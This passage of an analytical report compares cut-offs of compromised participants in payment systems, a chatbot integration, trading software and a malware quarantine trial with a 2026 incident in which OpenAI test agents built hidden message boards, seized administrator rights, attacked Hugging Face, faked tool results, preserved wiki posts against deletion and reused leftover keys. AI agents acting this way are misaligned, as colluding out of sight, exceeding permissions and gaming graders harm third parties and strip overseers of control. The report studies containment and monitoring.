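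The argument is strongest for harms such as a leaked medical file and weaker for the purely financial losses that make one failure lead to another. Nagaraj and Lee count an irrevocable payment as irreversible harm, but money can fully compensate the person who lost it. Bank capital keeps a bank able to pay its creditors after a loan goes bad, even though it doesn't undo the loss. A reserve could do the same for the supplier left with unwanted steel.

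Insurance is one way to provide such a reserve. Insurers and courts regularly price injuries and privacy breaches, so the lack of a natural exchange rate doesn't rule this out. The prices involve value judgements, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, but people can agree on them in a contract. Insurers would have more trouble estimating how often claims will occur, because harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods. If thousands of insured agents shared a model, one fault could also produce thousands of claims at once.

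A deposit from the agent's owner is closer to a clearing house's initial margin. If a marketplace lets an agent have at most five unfinished orders of up to $200 each, a $1,000 deposit would cover their full value. The marketplace could pay suppliers from it immediately and settle any dispute with the owner later. Deposits would also make it expensive to create large numbers of disposable agents.

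Without such a cap, the right deposit is much harder to calculate. In an illustrative simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, one task in a thousand causes at least 210 times the average harm. If the average were $1, a deposit of $50, or 50 times the average, would still fall far short in those cases. Such extreme harm occurs partly because a single attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them and give the agent access to more systems. Estimating these risks separately and multiplying the averages understated the average harm in the simulation by about half.

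Escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, deals most directly with the problem of the three banks. If the manufacturer's money is already in escrow when the supplier buys the steel, the marketplace can disconnect the purchasing agent and still pay the supplier. The amount is known in advance, so nobody has to predict how bad an attack might be. But the manufacturer's money is tied up for the whole job, and somebody has to judge whether the parts are good enough for the supplier to be paid.

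Escrow supports part of Nagaraj and Lee's case, because it delays an irreversible step rather than paying for the damage afterwards. It protects only what the parties thought to put in it. If the purchasing agent sends the manufacturer's confidential designs to the wrong supplier, returning the payment does not recover the designs.

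## What happened when payment, software and internet operators cut participants off?

Payment, software and internet operators can quickly cut off a compromised participant, but it is rarely possible to tell whether this stopped anything from spreading, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in which an internet provider quarantined customers whose home devices carried malware. After two weeks, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of malware, compared with 74% of those the provider left alone.

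The table compares that trial with four attacks on companies. C-Edge Technologies runs banking software for small Indian banks. Drift is an AI chat product that companies use to talk to customers. ION Markets sells software that banks and brokers use to process futures trades. The fourth company supplied technology to US banks, and the researchers who studied the attack withheld its name and the dates. Mirai, the malware in the trial, infects devices such as cameras and printers.

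| | C-Edge, 2024 | Drift, 2025 | ION, 2023 | Unnamed US supplier | Mirai trial, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault began | Unknown | Break-in from March, data theft from 8 August | Unknown | Secret | Varied by customer |
| Noticed | By 26 July | By 20 August | 31 January | Secret | When a daily list showed the infection |
| Who cut the link | Payments operator, by 31 July | Salesforce on 20 August, Google on 28 August | ION itself, 31 January | The supplier itself, on discovery | Internet provider, after the list arrived |
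| Who lost service | About 300 banks | Users of Drift, then of its maker's other products | 42 clients | More than 50 banks and similar firms | Infected customers |
| Knock-on effects | Customers could not pay or withdraw cash | None reported | Late reports to regulators | Other banks ran short of cash | Some people could not work |
| Return | 1 August, after an outside audit | 7 September, after an outside review, but not for Drift | In stages from about 6 February, after outside tests | In stages, after malware checks | By form, with staff help or after 30 days |
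| Did it stop the spread? | Unknown | Known theft had already ended | Unknown | Not measured | Sped up cleaning; spread not measured |

ION and the US supplier took themselves offline, so no hub quarantined them. But the companies that relied on them lost service just as suddenly.

### Three hundred banks offline

C-Edge connects small banks to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs India's retail payment systems. In July 2024 some of C-Edge's computers caught ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. NPCI announced in *Interruption in retail payments* (2024) that it had temporarily isolated C-Edge to protect the wider payment system.

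Accounts of the timing differ. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, says NPCI learned of the attack on Friday 26 July. The Indian news agency PTI, in *NPCI re-establishes connectivity with C-Edge after ransomware attack*, dates both the outage and the isolation to Monday 29 July. NPCI announced the isolation on Wednesday 31 July but did not say when it began. If KPMG's date is right, NPCI took three to five days to act.

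Around 300 banks lost access, mostly cooperatives and regional rural banks. Their customers could not withdraw cash from ATMs or send money through UPI, India's instant payment system. An official told PTI that these banks handled less than 1% of national payment volume and that nobody had reported a financial loss. The cutoff therefore had little effect on national payments, but customers whose only account was at one of these banks could make no electronic payments.

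The ransomware, rather than the isolation, may have caused some of this disruption. If the attack had already stopped C-Edge's software, payments would have failed anyway. By 1 August, though, NPCI's isolation of the banks was probably keeping them offline, because service returned when NPCI reconnected them.

NPCI restored the connection after an independent forensic firm reviewed C-Edge's systems (NPCI, 2024). The firm confirmed that C-Edge had isolated the infected computers, and scanned the rest to make sure they were clean. The attack had not reached the banks' own systems. The isolation lasted between one and three days, so a rule like DTCC's, which requires 72 hours of normal operation before reconnection, would have kept the banks offline longer.

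The audit does not show whether NPCI stopped the ransomware from spreading by cutting the connection. C-Edge isolated the infected computers itself, and NPCI did not say whether this happened before or after the cut. If it happened before, the ransomware may already have had no way into the payment network. The ransomware apparently did not spread in the days between the warning and the cut, which also suggests that the danger was limited. But NPCI could not have known this at the time, and leaving the connection open to keep 1% of payments running would have put the other 99% at risk.

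### Revoking a chatbot's keys

Salesforce stores customer records for other companies. Many of those companies had linked their records to Drift, a program owned by the software firm Salesloft. For these links, Drift held access tokens, which are digital keys that let one program into another without a password.

Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that hackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-storage site GitHub between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. Nothing in Salesloft's description of the breach suggests that Drift's AI misbehaved, and the hackers did not need to trick it.

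*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce records. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token, without customers having to do anything, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace.

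The last known theft, however, was two days earlier. The hackers may have already taken everything they wanted, or the revocation may have prevented more thefts, and the public record doesn't show which.

The revocation also did not cover a second route. On 9 August the hackers had used tokens from Drift's email product to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August Google confirmed this, revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers who did not link Drift to Salesforce were safe. Salesforce could not have protected the Google accounts, because it could revoke only the tokens for its own service. Larsen and colleagues eventually advised customers to treat every token that Drift held as potentially stolen.

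Neither company could undo the theft. The hackers searched the copied data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud, and these passwords and keys still worked after the Drift tokens had stopped working. Each affected customer had to search its own records for exposed secrets and change them. If an operator disconnected an AI agent after the agent had leaked a password, the agent's owner would likewise have to search for exposed secrets and change them.

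On 28 August, as the known scope of the attack grew, Salesforce also disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's other products. It restored them ten days later but kept Drift disconnected, with no date for its return. By then, Salesloft had hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, which checked the repairs and confirmed that Drift's systems were separate from the rest. The investigation found only limited snooping in the main Salesloft application, so Salesforce had probably cut off products that were safe to use.

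### A supplier that took itself offline

On the morning of 31 January 2023, staff at a London bank found that their software for processing futures trades had stopped working. They told the supplier, ION, and waited hours for an email confirming that the system was down, according to *Hacked off*, a Risk.net article. Lukken (2023), in *FIA's CEO Walt Lukken speaks on cyber resilience before CFTC*, recalled that his futures trade association first heard talk of a possible cyberattack at about 7:30 a.m. in New York (12:30 p.m. in London). For most of that morning, clients could not tell whether ION's system had simply failed or whether ION also put them at risk.

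Ransomware hit ION. The company disconnected the affected servers itself, according to its statement *Cleared Derivatives Cyber Event*. This left 42 clients without service, WatersTechnology reported in *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*, and some had to process trades by hand.

Some clients may also have cut contact from their side, but the evidence is thin. *Futures industry must hone comms after Ion hack* reports that the attack took down communication between banks and suppliers. It cites Keith Todd, head of the software firm Trading Technologies, who wanted an emergency email system for times when security teams block email domains. Blocking a hacked supplier's email is sensible because the hackers might be sending it, but it also removes the supplier's easiest way to tell clients what has happened and when they can safely reconnect.

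Exchanges and clearing houses responded more mildly. Lukken said they extended deadlines and kept their clearing windows open longer. The Chicago exchange CME monitored its affected members more closely, according to *Minutes of the March 8, 2023 Meeting* (2023), published by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. Fewer than a fifth of CME's clearing members were affected. Extra time suited firms that were slow because they had lost a supplier, but it would have been a poor response if the ransomware had been spreading through their connections to CME.

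ION spent the following weekend rebuilding its systems. The hackers said that somebody had paid the ransom and that they had handed over the decryption key, while ION declined to comment, according to Bloomberg's *ION Trading UK Prepares to Bring Clients Back Online After Cyber Attack* (2023). Because a key would not prove that the hackers had gone, ION had the security company CrowdStrike test the rebuilt systems, and started with two "template clients" before moving on to others. By 6 February it had completed only 6 of 33 main recovery steps, although the rest were at least 79% done.

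Clients began to return that night, as Robertson reported in *ION brings clients back online after ransomware attack* (2023). Because they returned in stages, any problem the tests had missed would have reached only a few clients at first. Lukken's association also gave firms reconnection guidance that SIFMA had developed with the US Treasury. But restoring the software did not clear the backlog. On 10 February the CFTC (2023) said that firms were still having trouble sending it accurate data on time.

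The attack affected only ION's services for cleared derivatives, according to The TRADE's *ION suffers cyber attack on derivatives platform*. ION's statement doesn't show whether it disconnected the servers in time or its other products were already separate enough that the attack couldn't reach them.

### What other banks lost

Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, measured how a shared supplier's outage affected other firms. More than 50 banks, credit unions and similar firms used the unnamed US supplier to send payments over the Federal Reserve's Fedwire network. When the supplier discovered an attack, it took its systems offline to limit the damage. Its users still had money but lost their usual way of sending it.

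The researchers compared payments from these users with payments from unaffected banks to the same recipients on the same days. They estimate that the outage cut the number of payments from users by 33% on the first day, and their value by 46%. Users normally sent 0.7% of the value that passed through Fedwire, so the outage disrupted about 0.32% of that value.

Users could still send payments by typing them into a website or telephoning the Federal Reserve, which usually accepted three payments per call. These alternatives limited the damage, but both required staff who already had authorisation and knew the identity checks. On the first day, 26% of users sent nothing, compared with a normal 7%. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and users prioritised their largest payments.

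Kotidis and Schreft conclude that contingency plans cut the disruption by more than half, since without them users would have sent no payments. This depends on the 46% estimate. In the raw figures, the value of users' payments was 72% lower than on the same day a week earlier, so the plans would have saved only 28% of the previous week's value. The raw comparison is cruder, but the fall was similar when measured against dates two weeks, a month and a year before. Kotidis and Schreft found in the 2023 version that bank size made no difference, but they report in the published version (2025) that large banks coped better.

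Restoring service seems to have helped too, though perhaps less than the paper suggests. On the last day of the attack, the value of payments was down 18% across all users, but 46% among those still waiting for the supplier. The researchers attribute the difference to the restored service. But in the days before, when the supplier had reconnected almost nobody, users' payments were down only 20%. The users still waiting at the end may have been those that had coped worst all along.

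The shortage then spread to banks that had never used the supplier ("innocent-bystander banks" in an earlier version of the paper, 2022), because banks rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. About 60% of receiving banks normally got some money from the supplier's users, on average 15% of their incoming payments. For each extra 1% of exposure to those users, a bank's incoming payments fell by about 0.7% on the first day.

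These banks found money elsewhere. Small ones became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve, some larger ones borrowed in the market, and very large ones with ample reserves used those. They also sent more payments in the evening. Their own payments fell on the first day, but the researchers could not rule out chance, so the shortage mostly did not spread beyond them. In Gilbert's example, CHIPS in the 1980s had no such backup unless the Federal Reserve stepped in.

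These banks could be harmed without any malware reaching them. Companies that rely on a supplier of AI agents could be harmed in the same way if an operator disconnects that supplier.

The study does not show whether going offline kept the attack out of the users' systems. Kotidis and Schreft treat a complete halt in users' payments as equivalent to the attack spreading to them. By that measure, the worst case was a loss of 0.7% of Fedwire payments, about twice the actual loss. But hackers inside 50 banks might also send false payments or move on to other banks, so the comparison probably understates the harm the supplier's decision could have prevented.

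### A randomised trial of quarantine

Mirai spreads by searching the internet for poorly protected devices, such as cameras that still have their factory password. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks hacked computers, sent the provider a daily list of infected connections. The researchers randomly assigned customers on the list to three groups.

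| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, for services such as security tools, webmail and online banking. If they tried to visit another site, they saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. The email group received a message about the infection but kept full access. The researchers counted a customer as clean only if the infection did not reappear in the following 21 days.

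Çetin and colleagues report that 92% of infections were cleaned up among quarantined customers, compared with about 74% among customers who were neither quarantined nor notified. Most of the infections would therefore have cleared without quarantine, which added about 18 percentage points. With about forty customers in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33 points. If the provider had quarantined everyone, it might have attributed the full 92% to quarantine. NPCI and Salesforce left no similar group connected, so they can't separate the effect of their cutoffs from what would have happened anyway.

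Many infections cleared without help because Mirai usually disappears when the device's owner restarts it. In the group that received no notification, 37% of infections vanished within an hour. When the researchers restarted infected devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, most caught Mirai again within an hour, one router in under two minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five had another infection in the next five months. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for why so few did.

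AI agents would probably recover on their own less often. In the AgentWorm experiments, the hostile text survived every restart. Quarantine might therefore make a bigger difference for agents, but their owners would also have more cleanup to do.

Quarantine may have worked mainly by getting people's attention. In interviews, nearly all of the quarantined customers remembered the message, compared with half of the emailed ones. But quarantine also gave people a reason to act, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. Many misunderstood the problem. About a third of quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera, though around 40% took the effective step of unplugging a device.

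Getting reconnected was much easier than at DTCC. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. After two quarantines within 30 days, they lost this option and had to ask the provider's staff to release them. Anyone who did nothing got their connection back after 30 days. The provider could check whether a device was clean only by waiting to see whether it appeared on the list again.

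In an earlier study of malware in general, Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted 1,736 quarantines among 1,208 customers, so about 30% of the quarantines were repeats. An internet provider can tolerate repeats because it can quarantine the connection again. A payment network would have more to lose by trusting the owner of a hijacked purchasing agent, because the agent might make an irreversible payment before the network noticed the mistake.

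Even under this easy form of quarantine, 18 of the 97 earlier customers said they could not work, and some were running small businesses from home. About half of all quarantined customers called the help desk. The provider pays for those calls and may lose the angriest customers, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whose devices Mirai would have attacked next. Çetin and colleagues think this is why few providers quarantine anyone.

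The trial measured how quickly customers got rid of Mirai but did not measure how many infections quarantine prevented on other devices. A quarantined device could not search the wider internet for victims, so each quarantine must have prevented some attacks. But coverage was poor. The researchers' own sensors detected about 150 infected addresses a day in the provider's consumer network, while Shadowserver's list included only around a tenth as many. The sensors' daily count had fallen below 80 by the end of the trial, but the researchers did not measure how much of that fall was due to quarantine. Infections also cleared quickly at the provider's cheaper broadband brand, which quarantined nobody. After 14 days, 74% of its infected customers were clean, the same share as among the trial customers who were told nothing.

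Devices could also catch Mirai from the customers of other providers. Worldwide, about 88% of the infected addresses that the researchers traced belonged to home broadband companies. Those companies could in principle disconnect most of the infected devices, but only if many companies took part and had far better lists of those devices.

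## What happened when misbehaviour spread among OpenAI's own agents?

On 5 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a server that its AI agents had turned into an unauthorised message board. Two days later it restarted its tests, and within about a day agents had built another board on the replacement server. About 700 of the agents later attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI contained its agents in late July by stopping the tests, removing the server and withdrawing the model that most of them ran on.

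These agents were in training and in internal tests, not working for customers. OpenAI owned the agents, the computers and the server, so it could disconnect any of them without asking anyone. The table lists the times somebody cut off agents or removed their messages, including on a German website that other OpenAI agents used.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they cut | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
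| June | A wiki's administrator | Pages that agents had written | Agents posted backup pages |
| 5 July | OpenAI | The server and the agents' credentials | Agents built a new board by 8 July |
| 12 July | Unknown | Many of the agents, all at once | The rest continued, less actively |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | The agents' access to its systems | That attack ended, but agents kept attacking OpenAI's systems |
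| 19–29 July | OpenAI | The tests, the server and the model | OpenAI reported no relapse |

### Notes on a package server

Each agent worked in a sandbox, which was supposed to isolate it from other agents and, for many tasks, from the internet. But agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use the same login to fetch packages from one internal server.

On 12 May an agent in training could not find a file its task required. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. Their ordinary login let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything. By 26 May, partly by using information from the notes, agents had found a way to make the server contact the internet for them.

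Some people at OpenAI saw this early. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

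OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but signs of hacking may have looked routine in a hacking test. By the time of the advice, agents had held administrator rights on the server for about a day. Two days later they were running their own programs on it.

The shutdown came only after the agents overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and altered settings. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They built a replacement, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the loss of the message board as a side effect of the rebuild. The tests resumed on 7 July.

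### A new board on the new server

The repairs closed the old routes, and the first few attempts to reach the internet through the new server failed. But the server had other flaws, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

Later that day the agents were also exchanging messages again. They had written notes in files on the old server, but now they put messages in the names of folders, which any agent could create with the minimal permissions it needed to install software on the new one.

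The fullest account of the next five days is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They traced the main board to one agent whose task was impossible. The agent had spent hours probing the server and had noticed other agents’ traffic. It then created a folder and used the folder’s name to ask for help.

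Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The board grew partly because OpenAI, which did not know about it, launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

The misbehaviour was partly contagion and partly a common-cause failure. Agents learned from the main board once it existed, and its founder's message drew in the others. But another group had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, and the main board's founder did not know about it. Disconnecting either founder would probably have left the other board running.

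The agents also had a problem in common, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

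### How 700 agents joined an attack

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of text that proves it succeeded. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate this text without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting it, but they wrongly believed that the program marking their work would check how they had obtained it. So they searched for ways to fool the marking program, and some thought that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold useful information.

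On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next day the same agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent confirmed that the method worked. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, and found that participation rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The agents eventually gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and source code.

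Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did.

Removing one agent would have achieved little once it had shared what it knew. The board's founder was running low on its computing budget when another agent with the same task and a larger budget arrived. The founder sent its notes to the new agent, which then coordinated work by hundreds of agents. Agents' messages also survived when a fault reset their sandboxes. One agent lost part of its memory in a reset and then found messages on the board that it did not remember writing.

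A mass removal happened by accident at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that had done most to coordinate the attack were all gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the agents, but they do not know which process or why.

Activity then fell sharply, probably in large part because so many agents had been lost, though the attack had also failed to produce anything useful about the marking program. The remaining agents could still do serious harm, and on 13 July they seized administrator rights on OpenAI's replacement server.

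Hugging Face locked the agents out the same day. Some agents tried their old credentials, found that they no longer worked, and either reported this on the board or waited for the service to recover. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1.2 million entries from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, all supplied by OpenAI. By tracing a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. The counts of agents and messages therefore seem fairly reliable, although some agents also communicated elsewhere.

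They had less freedom to investigate other questions. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed the questions in advance. It could also remove non-public information from the published report. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the decision to continue the test on 27 June and for the shutdown on 5 July.

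The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. These assistants made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the original agents had faked, although every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test.

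### Why the first shutdown failed

OpenAI had erased the old messages and launched new agents on 7 July, so hostile text surviving in an agent's memory or files does not explain this relapse, as it often did in the laboratory experiments described earlier. There was still a shared server that agents could write to, a set of tasks that many of them could not complete, and a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was running.

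OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the incident as a break-in and repaired the server accordingly. One OpenAI team had already seen the board in May, and OpenAI responders had found it on 27 June. OpenAI has not explained why this information did not reach the leaders of the July response.

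Understanding the board might not have been enough, because agents still had a reason to build one. It let them share discoveries and continue each other's work, which was especially useful on tasks that none could finish alone. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. Both investigations document these incentives. It is plausible, though an inference, that agents would have found another channel whatever OpenAI repaired, since they started two boards by different methods on 8 July. Repeating the evaluation without the impossible tasks would be a stronger test, but neither report describes doing this.

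The effect of training is less certain. OpenAI reports that during one of the training runs used to produce the research model, agents increasingly shared data with each other through unauthorised channels. It thinks training rewarded this behaviour and "likely" made the package server a more obvious place for messages. If so, erasing the board did not remove the model's tendency to use such channels.

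OpenAI does not report a comparison with a similar model trained without a board, and training was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. The founder of the main board created its first folder about seven hours before it used one to send a message. It therefore seems more likely that the founder discovered the idea of using folders to send messages than that it remembered it from training, although training may still have encouraged the agent to look for other agents.

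### The second containment

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a computer outside their sandbox and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

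Some of these agents ran on a different model from the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They found keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server and used them to regain administrator rights. Wijk and colleagues also saw signs that a later group had rediscovered the message board and copied its method of signing messages. Replacing the agents, or even the model, was therefore not enough to stop the misbehaviour while the old agents' files remained available.

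On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two incidents were connected. It disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It also stopped ExploitGym from running, temporarily blocked all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes, and later removed the package server from them.

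By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI had full authority over these models but did not have a complete list of where they were running.

This time OpenAI had removed the tasks, the model and the shared server. Its August reports describe no relapse, but they cannot show which of the three removals was necessary. OpenAI also went much further than disconnecting the agents known to have misbehaved, by stopping all use of the research model and models derived from it.

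### A message board on someone else's website

In May and June, other OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, to trade answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI did not control the site. The agents had timed tasks that involved finding information on the web, and OpenAI had intended to let them read websites but not write to them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

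Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters reported that they counted more than 15,000 edits. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

According to a timeline compiled by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began posting on 24 May, and the wiki's administrator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up what looked like spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June agents noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order. The agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ" and posted a notice of where to find them.

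The administrator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, according to Business Today (2026). At one stage the administrator was deleting about 100 pages a day, while agents were making nearly 2,000 edits a day. These figures are not directly comparable because a page can contain many edits, but the agents could write faster than one volunteer could delete. The administrator could not stop the agents and may not have known whose they were.

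The deletions also destroyed evidence. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, much of the record of the agents' activity was gone by the time the researchers arrived. OpenAI avoided losing evidence on 5 July by keeping a copy of the old server's storage. Making the wiki read-only would have closed this channel and preserved the pages, but also stopped people from editing it.

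Edits fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a last burst on another topic on 1 and 2 July. Willison writes that this was "presumably because OpenAI shut them down", but the tasks may simply have ended. If OpenAI did stop the agents, no public evidence shows that it did so because of the wiki. There is little reason to credit the administrator's deletions, since agents kept posting for weeks after the deletions began.

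Closing one wiki would have left other outside channels open. Reuters later reported traces of OpenAI's agents on at least ten more websites, including a chemistry wiki that a schoolteacher had set up in 2008. Volunteers then found more, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Nobody has shown that agents moved to these sites because of the deletions. OpenAI was better placed than the sites' owners to stop the posts, because it could have blocked its agents from writing to the internet at all.

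### Test agents and customers' agents

The conditions in the July tests made misbehaviour more likely than in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. It also gave many agents tasks they could not complete. When OpenAI later tested agents with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

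That result is encouraging, but OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary. A lower rate per agent also gives limited protection when a company runs very many agents, because a single agent's note can start a message board. Customers' agents also share package servers, documents and public websites, and they can pass messages through any of these that they can write to. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 472* that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to create their own communication systems.

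In other respects OpenAI had an easier job than the operator of a service for customers' agents would have. Its first response failed even though it could read its agents' reasoning, inspect the server's storage and stop every test without interrupting a customer's work.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new sandboxes have two separate layers of network controls, so an agent that breaks through one should still be unable to reach the internet. OpenAI no longer lets high-risk jobs reach the internet directly or through another service, but jobs that need web pages can use a controlled store of saved copies. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. These changes address the routes that agents used in both May and July, but agents found previously unknown flaws each time and may find more.

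OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It already had such monitors but had not used them on the July tests. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This may make the system look better than it is, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this incident.

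Staff received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue, so detection was only part of the problem. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine and responders had correctly identified its source, so this rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe. Separate rules, still in development in August, are meant to address this by requiring staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents, among other behaviours.

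OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff took another 30 minutes to decide, a pause could come within about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. A pause that fast might have stopped the main July board while it was small, since it had 53 agents after three hours. OpenAI is also working on tools that stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

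OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If this works, agents should have less reason to build a new channel when they lose an old one. OpenAI has not yet published results showing that the training works.

OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a test and who may approve its restart. It is restarting research jobs individually under the new controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. An internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review the changes. OpenAI does not describe any requirement for an outside report before a restart, whereas DTCC requires one before a disconnected firm can reconnect.

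## Which companies could disconnect AI agents today, and which agents could none of them reach?

Model providers, agent platforms, cloud hosts, tool registries, identity services and payment networks could each disconnect AI agents today. Each controls only one of the things an agent needs, so an agent that loses one may keep working with the others. None of these companies can switch off an agent that runs on a downloaded model on someone's own computer, though they can refuse to serve it.

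| Hub | What it can see | Smallest unit it can cut | When the cut takes effect | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going into and out of the model, and the customer's account | One response, then one account | At the next request | Saved logins, scheduled programs, orders already placed |
| Agent platform inside a company | Registered agents, their owners and permissions | One agent | When an administrator acts | Unregistered agents |
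| Cloud host | Network traffic, computing use, calls to its own services | One agent's permissions or one machine | Within minutes if automated | Accounts with other companies, copies on other hosts |
| Registry | Packages and downloads | One package | At the next download | Copies already installed |
| Identity service | Sign-ins, and the services they lead to | One access token | At once, or when the token expires | Keys that other companies issued, data already copied |
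| Payment network | Amount, payee and time | One payment or one card token | At the next payment | Completed payments, other ways to pay |

### Model providers

A model provider can stop an agent more directly than any other hub can, because the agent cannot decide what to do next once the provider stops answering its requests.

AI providers' terms give them wide powers to disconnect agents. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic's usage policy lets it "throttle, suspend, or terminate" the access of a customer who breaks the policy. Anthropic can also block or modify individual outputs, so it has milder options than closing an account. OpenAI's Terms of Use, as quoted by ConductAtlas, go further and allow suspension "at any time for any reason".

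ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, or if a supplier cuts off a service Anthropic needs. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses, including lost data and profits. DTCC's rule gives DTCC similar protection, but a regulator had to approve that rule first.

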